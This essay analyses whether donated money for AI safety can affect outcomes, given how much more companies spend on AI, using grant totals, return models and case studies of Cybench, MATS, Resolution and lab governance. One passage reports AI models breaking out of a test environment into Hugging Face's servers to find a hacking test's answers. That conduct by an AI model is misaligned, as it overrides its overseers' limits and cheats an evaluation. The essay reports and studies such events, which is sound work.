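# Can philanthropic funding shape AI outcomes when commercial AI spending is vastly larger?

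## How large is the gap, and does the ratio tell us anything?

Safety philanthropy is donated money meant to reduce serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It pays for research into how AI systems behave and how people can keep control of them, for courses and fellowships that bring newcomers into that work, and for policy work and advocacy. Many donors worry that very capable systems could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape human control. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, began supporting this work in 2015 under the name Open Philanthropy. Since then, a handful of companies have come to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on capital, mainly the data centres and chips that AI runs on.

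Whether philanthropic funding can affect what commercial spending produces depends on leverage, the change in outcomes that a donated dollar causes, which is different from that dollar's share of all spending. Judging leverage requires estimating the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the grant. If a company would have hired and trained the same researcher anyway, a fellowship for her had little leverage, however good her work turns out to be. Donors also look for neglectedness, which is how little money and attention a task already receives relative to its importance. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy listed importance, neglectedness and tractability (whether a donor has clear openings to make progress) as its tests for choosing a cause.

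### The donors and the ratio

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns a large stake in the company OpenAI. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and steers their grants. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that donates money and also invests for profit. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors and takes none from major AI companies or their employees. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, from Moskovitz. Lightcone Commons, which launched in July 2026, has part-time evaluators who recommend grants for a group of funders to make.

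The figures below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), as it stood on 1 November. Manifund is itself a small grant platform, and many of the bulletin's numbers are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected for 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
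| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| Six smaller funders | 32 | 93 |
| Total | about 566 | about 1,850 |

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent a combined $410 billion on capital in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Big tech's AI spending balloons to $725 billion this year* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. In 2026, Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026). These plans total up to about $740 billion.

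The ratio of the four companies' capital spending to safety giving is about 720 to 1 for 2025 and about 400 to 1 for 2026. The ratio has nearly halved, while the gap in dollars has grown by almost $330 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four companies' capital spending at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that pace, all the safety giving expected for the year would cover less than one day of their capital spending.

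I would not lean on either ratio for more than its order of magnitude.

Much of the 2026 giving is still a forecast. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had published no list of them. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. Without those two figures, the 2026 ratio is about 530 to 1. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion looks firmer, since the head of its AI grantmaking reported commitments of $352 million in August alone in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). But a commitment can cover several years, as with $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI, whereas the four companies had already spent over $515 billion of their 2026 total by the end of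 September.

Some dollars also appear twice. Coefficient gave the training organisation BlueDot Impact $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. Manifund thinks such overlaps don't change the overall picture, which seems right, since the funders that pass on others' money are mostly small. Other giving is missing. Astralis, for example, has no 2025 figure, although it gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months.

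The larger problem is that the capital spending covers more than the most advanced AI systems. Amazon's includes warehouses, although Fortune (2026) reported that the companies' spending now goes more heavily to AI computing than before. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. For a donor who wants to influence how frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models) build their systems, research budgets are a closer comparison. R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic alone spends about ten times as much on research and development in a year as all the listed donors expect to give.

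### How the balance changed

Commercial spending was already large and has grown quickly. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) reports Bloomberg's figures for the same four companies: $31 billion a decade ago and $359 billion in 2025. Goldman's *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (2026) puts 2024 spending at just over $200 billion. Bloomberg's and the Financial Times's figures for 2025 differ by $51 billion, about ninety times that year's safety giving.

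The table's figures for philanthropic funding up to 2024 come mainly from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a post on the forum LessWrong that combines grant records with older estimates.

| Year | Donors and labs | Estimated safety giving | Capital spending, four companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy starts funding AI safety | no total | about $31 billion |
| 2017 | A small field with few funders | about $9 million | no figure |
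| 2019 | SFF starts making grants | about $40 million | no figure |
| 2022 | The FTX Future Fund gives about $32 million, then collapses | no total | no figure |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy gives about $46 million and SFF about $30 million | no total | no figure |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy commits about $50 million to technical research | about $111 million | just over $200 billion |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving expands its AI programme | about $566 million | $359–410 billion |

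Different people made these counts using different rules, so the growth rates are rough. Even so, safety giving grew about sixtyfold between 2017 and 2025, much faster than capital spending.

The FTX Future Fund, financed by the fortune behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and shut when the exchange went bankrupt that November. It gave $32 million in about half a year, compared with $46 million from Open Philanthropy in all of 2023, so the field suddenly lost one of its largest donors. The bankruptcy also forced many recipients to return later grants. The fund was part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Readers discussing *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* noted that the movement's total grants have fallen since 2022, but the decline seems to come from global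 health, while other fields are stable or growing. Safety giving recovered, though it still depends heavily on Coefficient, which accounts for 72% of the 2025 total.

### Why totals for one year disagree

The 2024 figure of $111 million includes $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Coefficient now says that it committed $168 million that year to technical safety, security and field-building (funding courses, fellowships and new organisations so that more people can work on a problem). For technical safety alone, its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. These numbers can all be correct because they use different definitions of "AI safety", and some count commitments while others count published grants.

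Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) implies a far higher total for 2024. It puts climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023 and estimates that this was about 20 times the safety giving of 2024, which would put safety giving at $450–750 million. The 2024 ratio of capital spending to safety giving is about 1,800 to 1 with the low total and between 270 and 440 to 1 with the high one. The ratio therefore fell sharply in 2025 if the low total is used, but rose if the high one is. A trend in these ratios is reliable only if the same person counted both years in the same way.

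The comparison should also include what the labs spend on their own safety teams, but a reliable figure is hard to find. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimated $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million, by multiplying the size of the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the smaller company Conjecture by average pay, then doubling the result to cover overheads. It called this probably too low because companies use so much computing, and the estimate is now years old. More recent attempts don't measure spending. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* counted publications, and its author doubts that they track effort. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggested from rough staffing numbers that the people focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. If that flight holds 300 people, each earning $1 million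 a year, the same doubling gives $600 million, slightly more than all the donors gave in 2025. This is a guess based on a figure of speech, but it shows how much the missing number could change the comparison.

### Why a large ratio can mislead

Suppose that the good done by spending on a task follows a logarithmic curve:

V(S) = k ln S

Here S is the total that already goes to the task from every source, and k stands for the task's importance. Each doubling of S then adds the same amount of good, k ln 2. The value of one more dollar is the slope of the curve:

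dV/dS = k/S

If two equally important tasks receive $50 million and $5 billion a year, an extra dollar does 100 times as much for the first. Another $50 million would double the first budget, but the same gain on the second would cost $5 billion.

In this formula, S covers only spending on the same task, so building a data centre does not make a test for deceptive behaviour in AI models any less neglected. Using the full $740 billion in place of the $1.85 billion spent on safety would understate the value of a donated dollar by a factor of about 400, the ratio of the two figures. The labs' own safety work does belong in S wherever it addresses the same problem as a grant. If labs already spend as much as donors on a given problem, a donor's next dollar is worth half what you would calculate from donors' spending alone.

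The formula also implies that if giving rises from $566 million to $1.85 billion and nothing else changes, the marginal dollar does less than a third as much good as it did the year before. Coefficient usually moves money until the last dollar does about the same good everywhere. Under logarithmic returns, that means funding each task in proportion to its importance.

The curve is an assumption, and it fits badly at the start, where it makes the first dollar almost infinitely valuable. Coefficient Giving says that in its early years, a shortage of talent and strategic clarity held the work back. Its chief executive writes that many of its best grants became possible only after staff had recruited a founder or more or less created the organisation. Returns can therefore rise before they fall, and a task may receive little money because nobody yet knows how to spend it well.

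Importance and tractability can also change. Open Philanthropy said that its technical spending in 2024 had been too slow, partly because earlier results had disappointed it and partly because it had failed to notice that better AI models were raising the returns to research. Companies paid for those models, so in this respect their spending made safety grants more valuable.

### When the ratio does matter

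The argument changes when companies spend money against the aim of the grant. In a simple model, a donor who spends g against opponents who spend c wins with probability g/(g + c). When c is much larger than g, an extra donated dollar adds roughly 1/c to the chance of winning, so doubling the opponents' budget halves what that dollar achieves. Political fights over AI regulation can work this way, but c is then only what companies spend on the fight itself, which is far less than they spend on chips.

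Hiring is a milder case. Coefficient Giving says that some of the people it tries to recruit could earn millions a year doing safety work at large AI companies, and it does not plan to match that pay. Its grantees compete for the same people, and it has encouraged them to budget for higher salaries and more computing. Commercial money therefore makes the work donors want to fund more expensive. The loss is only partial when someone who turns down a nonprofit does useful safety work at a lab instead.

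Commercial spending can also shorten the time a grant has to work. Suppose a training programme needs three years before its graduates do useful research. If that research will matter for the next ten years, the programme has seven useful years. If faster AI progress shortens the ten years to four, the programme has only one, even though no company has spent money opposing it. The labs are trying to speed up progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October securities filing as a plan to use AI to accelerate AI research, backed by roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power.

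Donors can respond by giving sooner, but only as fast as they can find good projects. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to give tens of billions of dollars within several years and that too few people can vet the opportunities. It expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. Recruiters have good reason to stress the shortage, but Coefficient's conduct is consistent with the claim. Most of its grants now need approval from only one person besides the grant's investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation about a new institute meant to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, Coefficient approved $10 million for it.

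## What have grants for research and training bought?

Coefficient Giving argued that grants make a difference in October 2025, in the same article that compared safety giving with climate philanthropy. Much of its argument is that grants can fund public goods, such as independent tests of whether an AI model can hack or free datasets on how fast models improve. These are useful to governments, journalists and rival companies, but nobody earns much by producing them. Grants can also build expertise before governments are ready to regulate. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), chief executive Alexander Berger said that regulators could later hire the people whom donors had supported.

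Coefficient also says in the article that it can typically point new donors to grants it believes are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. It gives several reasons. Good Ventures turns down some grants that Coefficient's staff like, and some conservative policy groups may be a poor fit for Good Ventures. Many grantees want only a minority of their budget to come from one source, so a dollar from another donor lets Good Ventures add about a dollar of its own. Independent donors may notice opportunities that Coefficient has missed. Coefficient also argues that the whole field is short of money.

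The general shortage can't explain the multiple, because it raises the value of Good Ventures' own dollars just as much. Matching is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose a dollar at some grantee does v times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar elsewhere. The outside dollar does v, and the Good Ventures dollar that it unlocks does v instead of 1. The total gain is

v + (v − 1) = 2v − 1

If the grantee is no better than the marginal grant, v is 1 and the match adds nothing. For matching alone to produce a multiple between 2 and 5, v must be between 1.5 and 3. Matching therefore increases the value of a good grant that Good Ventures could not fully fund.

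Coefficient gives no calculation for its range, and it was recruiting donors when it published it. The extra value of other donors' money has probably shrunk since then, because Coefficient's share of safety giving falls from 72% in 2025 to about 54% in 2026, on Manifund's numbers. More importantly, the multiple only compares one kind of safety grant with another. It could be correct even if both achieved very little, so the case for safety grants depends on what past grants did. Most of the evidence on that comes from Coefficient or from organisations it pays.

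### A hacking test and a public data source

Open Philanthropy helped pay for *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well AI models can hack. It uses 40 puzzles from four professional-level competitions. In each one, the model types commands into a computer to find and exploit a weakness and recover a hidden string of text. Difficulty is measured by how long the first human team took to solve the puzzle, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Without hints, the best model in 2024 solved 17.5% of the puzzles, and no model solved one that had taken humans longer than 11 minutes.

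Governments began using the test within months. In December 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes reported on OpenAI's o1 model, which they had examined before its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The American institute used Cybench to test hacking, and o1 solved 45% of the puzzles with ten attempts at each. The institute tested biology with LAB-Bench, which Coefficient also supported. The British institute used 47 hacking challenges, 32 of them private.

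Some testing before release would have gone ahead without the grant. The British institute and OpenAI already had their own private hacking tests, and another group released a public, university-level set of challenges at about the same time. The grant probably bought a harder public test, sooner. This mattered most to the American institute because it built its hacking evaluation on Cybench.

It is harder to show that a Cybench score changed what any company released. The two institutes warned readers not to treat their results as a verdict on whether o1 was fit for release. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, but it gave more weight to the model's attacks on real software than to its Cybench score. Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the Cybench puzzles that Anthropic ran, on every attempt, and Anthropic judged the test no longer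 informative enough, about 20 months after its release. Tests on which models score close to the maximum can also mislead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that such tests obscured how much better Mythos Preview was than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at developing attacks. Tests and benchmarks made up about two thirds of the technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy had published by late 2024, so their short useful life is a real drawback.

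Epoch AI, which Coefficient also funds, has published data on computing power and trends in AI models since 2022. Coefficient points out that newspapers, the British government and the International AI Safety Report have cited this work, which shows that people read it but not that anyone acted on it. Anthropic's use of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number, is better evidence. The company built its own version to check whether its models were improving faster than before. It found that progress had sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the analysts placed the change. Anthropic then concluded, partly from interviews with its own researchers, that human research, not AI assistance, had caused the speed-up.

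Anthropic therefore used a method that donors had paid for in its safety assessment, though the method didn't settle the question. Without Epoch, Anthropic could still have built its own index, but outsiders would have found it harder to make a similar comparison. This is roughly what the public-goods argument predicts.

### Training researchers

The training programme MATS began as a side project of students connected with Stanford, and Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 in 2019. Fellows now spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London with experienced mentors. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reports 631 participants since late 2021 and more than 220 papers, with 75% of alumni working in AI alignment (making systems do what people intend), transparency or security.

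Many fellows already wanted such a career, so that 75% doesn't measure the programme's effect. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 78% worked on alignment, although more than a third of that group worked independently. If none of the alumni who didn't reply worked on alignment, the share among all alumni of those programmes would have been 36%.

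Most survey respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, though "possibly" is weak evidence that the program made the difference. Almost a third said they would have come without a stipend, so for them the useful spending was on mentors, colleagues and office space. Some founders were more definite. One respondent wrote that the safety lab Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. Another said that something like the research agenda of Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how models learn, would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later.

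About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 MATS places in summer 2026, and people who get through such strict selection would often do well elsewhere. According to an analysis of the 2025 MATS alumni survey, the respondents were mostly engaged and successful, so their answers give an upper bound on the programme's effect. MATS could learn more by following the applicants who narrowly missed a place, whom its mentors already rank.

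It also matters where the alumni work. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have all hired from MATS. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers more than 600 alumni of several fellowships, found that 80% of them worked in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. About 30 of the alumni, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs outside the explicit safety teams, according to a follow-up estimate. In 2024, two MATS alumni reported that they worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its general ability.

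In cases like those, safety funding may have trained staff for the commercial effort it was meant to make safer. The effect of the funding is harder to judge when alumni work on a lab's safety team. Some of their research needs access that only a lab can give, but the lab might have paid to train someone similar itself.

### Redwood and the Hugging Face breach

Redwood Research studies how people can keep control of AI systems that might work against them. Open Philanthropy gave it $9.42 million when it was new and later added $10.7 million. Coefficient gave it $36 million in November 2025.

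In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The models were looking for the answers to a hacking test they had been taking. OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to assess the models' behavior.

Berger told Smith that this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". That is plausible for Redwood itself, given how early the grants came, but less clear for the investigation. According to METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one Redwood employee contracted to METR did the work at OpenAI over six days. The Redwood researcher might have done the same job while working for another employer.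 OpenAI was also working with CrowdStrike, a commercial security company.

OpenAI had announced tighter controls on 21 July, eight days before it disclosed the nonprofits' role, so their findings can't have prompted those controls. But the nonprofits gave the public an account of the models' reasoning that OpenAI had not written, although OpenAI controlled their access and could redact the text. A security company could have traced the break-in, but it would have been less likely to have staff who had spent years thinking about why a model might do this. Grants had paid for much of that work.

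### What is scarce?

For years, people in the field argued over whether it lacked money or people. In 2015, Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours argued in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* that effective altruism needed skilled staff more than extra donors. The collapse of FTX in 2022 made money scarce again for many groups. "Talent" was also too broad a term, because the field had plenty of junior researchers but fewer people who could supervise them or start an organisation to employ them. In MATS's 2024 survey, 39% said they would benefit from job recommendations, and one respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years.

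By 2026 the argument had shifted to the shortage of grantmakers that Coefficient's recruiters describe. A former Coefficient grantmaker guessed in March that 30 to 60 people in the world were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. Each would have to handle $31 million to $62 million to place all the giving expected that year. Staff described good proposals that waited too long or failed because nobody had time to examine them. When Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, they said, the money that person would have granted usually stays in an account for another year.

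A sceptic who sometimes evaluates grants for SFF found this hard to believe. He named five established organisations that could each absorb another $10 million. He also noted that SFF's temporary evaluators allocate millions of dollars after a month or two of work, and argued that Coefficient could copy their method if it is sound and that SFF should stop using it if it isn't.

Coefficient's side replied that some good groups had recently received its money, while others wanted different donors or would have put extra funds to uses that fell below its bar. New staff would spend much of their time finding gaps and recruiting founders, which takes far longer than judging applications. That is a reasonable answer, but it narrows the claim, since many grantmakers are needed to create new groups but not to give more to known ones. New groups also need founders, and in September 2026 Coefficient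 opened a public call for them, *Project Tailwind*. More grantmakers will help only if suitable founders exist and would not have come forward otherwise.

### What can outsiders do without frontier-scale computing?

Much safety research needs only access to finished models. Zhang and colleagues built Cybench without training a model. In August 2026, MATS fellows and their co-authors showed that they could recover the hidden reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google through the companies' ordinary interfaces. They reported the flaw to the companies and proposed fixes.

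Other work needs a model's internal parameters, which researchers can download for small open models. MATS gives each fellow $2,000 of computing a week, or $24,000 over the 12-week programme. That can pay for many experiments on how a model represents an idea, or on how a change in training alters its behaviour, but the results may not hold in a frontier model. To find out how a new training method affects the largest systems, someone has to run it at that scale, which in practice means persuading a lab to do so.

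Coefficient's grant to Resolution tests how far extra funding can overcome these limits. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million of base funding and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Berger called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The money will pay for AI models that help with mathematical research and for small and medium-sized experiments, with "no large training runs".

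Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution wants to have reasons to expect that it will behave as intended. One approach is to prove that a training method makes unsafe behaviour acceptably unlikely, given enough training and data. Its researchers don't expect to prove this for real neural networks, but they hope to prove it under simplifying assumptions and then use experiments to bring real training closer to those assumptions. They also think theory provides a better way to check the results of automated research, because a proof can expose false progress that a rising test score would hide.

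This plan avoids the largest computing bills but still depends on labs. Resolution acknowledges that no existing theory nonprofit has yet changed how companies train frontier models. It also expects labs to withhold some of their best models unless outsiders have strong security. Even donors who can pay for chips can't buy access to a model that its owner won't share. For example, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face breach was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

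Some of the work funded by the $160 million might also have happened without it. Resolution's founders came from Timaeus and from the British institute's alignment team, including the institute's chief scientist, so many of them were already doing related work. Berger had said donors could train people for governments to hire, and had noted that government institutes struggle to keep staff. In this case, some staff left a government institute for a nonprofit. Resolution warns that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers, and it doesn't plan to hire newcomers who need substantial mentoring.

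Governments and AI companies also fund such research outside the labs. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a programme worth £27 million, and OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a $7.5 million contribution to it. Both amounts are far smaller than Coefficient's grant to Resolution. The grant most clearly adds scale, since Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff in one organisation within two years. Resolution also chose to be independent, partly so that it can speak out if it finds that alignment is harder than the labs assume.

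### Does this money crowd out work on present harms?

Some AI ethics scholars object to the direction of the research. In *The TESCREAL bundle*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) use the title's acronym for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's choices. They trace these ideas to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the same ideas and wealthy backers drive both the race to build general-purpose AI and much of the talk of making it safe, while existing systems harm marginalised people.

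*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes a community that sustains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and whose members then carry its assumptions into companies, universities and policy groups. The MATS case gives this argument some support, because Coefficient funds the programme, has hired some of its alumni and cites their careers as evidence of success. As a result, outsiders judge relatively little of the alumni's research, though that doesn't make the research wrong.

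Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argue in *AI safety on whose terms?* (Science, 2023) that technical work alone can't make AI safe, because the dangers also depend on who controls a system and who is exposed to it. They point out that companies were promoting safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products.

Defenders can reply that the risks have become less speculative. AI agents have broken into Hugging Face, and Cybench measures what models can do now. Some safety research also deals with everyday faults. MATS fellows, for example, helped show that AI assistants often tell users what they want to hear. This reply is weaker against Lazar and Nelson, who also complain about who sets the priorities.

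The best evidence on displacement concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already worried them more.

The experiments don't show what happened to grants or careers. If Coefficient hadn't funded AI safety, it would probably have spent the money on global health or animal welfare, which it also funds heavily, so AI ethics may have lost little of Coefficient's money. Other donors might have chosen differently. AI ethics is more likely to have lost researchers' time, because a student who takes a safety fellowship can't spend those months studying discrimination by hiring software. MATS's published survey results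 cover how the programme affected alumni's jobs and papers, but not which field they would otherwise have entered.

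## Did funding and owning AI companies give donors influence over them?

Research grants don't give donors a say in how companies train and release models. Some donors sought influence over those decisions by giving money to an AI lab or buying part of one. Donations to a charity don't come with shares, though a large donor can negotiate for a board seat. Investors own shares, which can rise in value and may carry votes.

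### Gifts to OpenAI, investments in Anthropic

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015, when Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other backers announced $1 billion in pledges. It received about $130 million of that, all as gifts, so none of these donors gained a share of the company that OpenAI later became.

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy added $30 million over three years, also as a gift, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The grant covered roughly a third of OpenAI's spending that year, but Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year the Amodeis and five colleagues founded Anthropic.

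Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, of $124 million, in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, led a $580 million round in 2022, mostly with money from his own companies. Anthropic gave him non-voting shares. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate sold them for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors, so the gain did not go to the causes Bankman-Fried had said he would fund.

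### Safer labs or a faster race?

On the favourable reading, this money put careful people in charge of technology that someone was going to build anyway. OpenAI started under a charity's control and had an early safety team. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to human-level AI before OpenAI did. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within eight months.

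Critics reply that donors helped create two of the leading competitors in a race the donors feared. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 pushed Google to move faster, and Anthropic then became another rival to both companies. Anthropic has also not committed to slowing down alone. Mowshowitz reads its securities filing to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company, but will take other steps to pace AI development only when the whole industry does.

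The first reading assumes that frontier labs would have appeared anyway, with less cautious leaders. The second assumes that early money was so scarce that, without these donors, the labs would have come later or not at all. A donor's credit and blame have to be judged on the same assumption. Tallinn shares responsibility for both Anthropic's safety policy and the competition it added if his money made the company possible, but he deserves less credit and less blame if it would have found other investors.

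The Open Philanthropy grant probably mattered little to OpenAI's survival, since OpenAI had rich founders and raised $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. Anthropic's founders had helped build GPT-3, and other investors would probably have backed them by 2021, though perhaps on terms less friendly to an unusual structure. The founders were also interested in doing good before the investments. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, co-founder Jared Kaplan recalls discussing with Dario Amodei, when both were doctoral students, which charitable causes could do the most good. The donors' money may therefore have changed the timing and terms of the labs' funding more than whether the labs existed or what their leaders believed. OpenAI's first donors have a stronger claim to have helped create a lab, because the nonprofit had no investors.

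### When OpenAI's board used its power

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal right to do this, and no investor could veto it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

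The directors could choose the chief executive, but they couldn't run a lab without its staff. Employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. A charity that controls a company whose workers own valuable shares should expect them to resist decisions that would make those shares worth less.

Altman's removal is a poor test of the influence Open Philanthropy bought in 2017. The funder's board seat had lapsed two years earlier, although Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, had once worked for Open Philanthropy. The board also gave staff almost no explanation, and a board with a documented safety case might have kept more of them on its side. Even so, donors who rely on formal control need to plan for the week after they use it.

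### Tallinn's two routes

Tallinn invested early in DeepMind and served on its board. Google bought the company in 2014, which ended whatever influence his shares had given him. He then backed Anthropic, and in 2023 he told Semafor that it was good to have a company focused on safety but that creating one was also proliferation. His investments made him money and gave him access to the people building AI, but they did not enable him to stop the competition between labs.

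His other route is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes grants through the S-process. Several evaluators each estimate how much good the next dollar would do at every applicant, and how quickly that value falls as the applicant receives more. Funders make similar estimates about the evaluators, which determine how much money is allocated using each evaluator's estimates. Software then allocates the money in small amounts, each to the use with the highest remaining value, and updates the values as budgets fill. The funders make the final decision.

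Suppose that an evaluator has $950,000 to direct. She values the first dollar to a testing lab at 10 and the first dollar to a campaign at 4, and both values fall in a straight line to zero at $1 million. If x and y are the amounts that the lab and the campaign have received, in millions of dollars, the software looks for the point where the next dollar does equal good at each:

10(1 − x) = 4(1 − y), with x + y = 0.95

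The first evaluator's best split of her $950,000 is $700,000 for the lab and $250,000 for the campaign, at which point she values the next dollar to either at 3. If a second evaluator who loves the campaign has already directed $875,000 to it, the first evaluator values another campaign dollar at only 0.5, so she directs her entire $950,000 to the lab.

One enthusiastic evaluator can therefore get a project funded without persuading the rest. A committee that averaged its members' scores might reject the same project, so the method suits a donor who wants to back unpopular ideas. It doesn't make the estimates more accurate, and an evaluator who overrates a project can still waste money on it. Lightcone Commons, whose team helped develop the technology, says donors have used it to distribute more than $100 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a smaller programme, Lightspeed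 Grants. On its own newer platform, donors who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to their giving in that round, which is meant to stop them from waiting for someone else to pay first.

Tallinn now favours efforts to restrict AI. He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and his listed policy priorities include certification of data centres, speed limits on AI development, liability laws and a global off-switch. These policies are meant to address a weakness in his earlier approach, which is that even a careful lab has to keep up with its rivals. A legal limit can bind all of them at once. But whether donors can win such limits depends on politics rather than on their shares in AI companies.

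### What owners can make the companies do

Olson (2026) reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the charity at the centre of the 2023 dispute, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of OpenAI and can appoint the company's board. Olson puts the stake at about $130 billion, which is consistent with OpenAI's $500 billion valuation in October 2025. At OpenAI's 2026 valuation of about $850 billion, the stake would be worth roughly $220 billion. Donors originally gave the charity $130 million, and its stake is now worth at least a thousand times as much, although later investors paid for most of the growth.

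Under the October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model. That is more direct power over an AI company than any research grant has given a donor. But when the agreement took effect, the foundation and the company had nearly the same board members, so the foundation's board was a weak check on the company's. The agreement also may not last. Fortune (2026) quoted an observer who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change it should the structure hinder a stock market listing.

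Anthropic separates control from ownership in another way. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that company law ordinarily lets stockholders elect, remove and sue directors, which pushes directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. Anthropic therefore created a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. A separate company belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally.

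| Holder | What it can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoint OpenAI's board; halt a release through its safety committee | Staff and suppliers can refuse to go along |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove most directors | It has no vote on general stockholder matters, and others can overrule it |
| Anthropic co-founders' company | Cast 50.1% of general stockholder votes | It can't choose the board majority alone |
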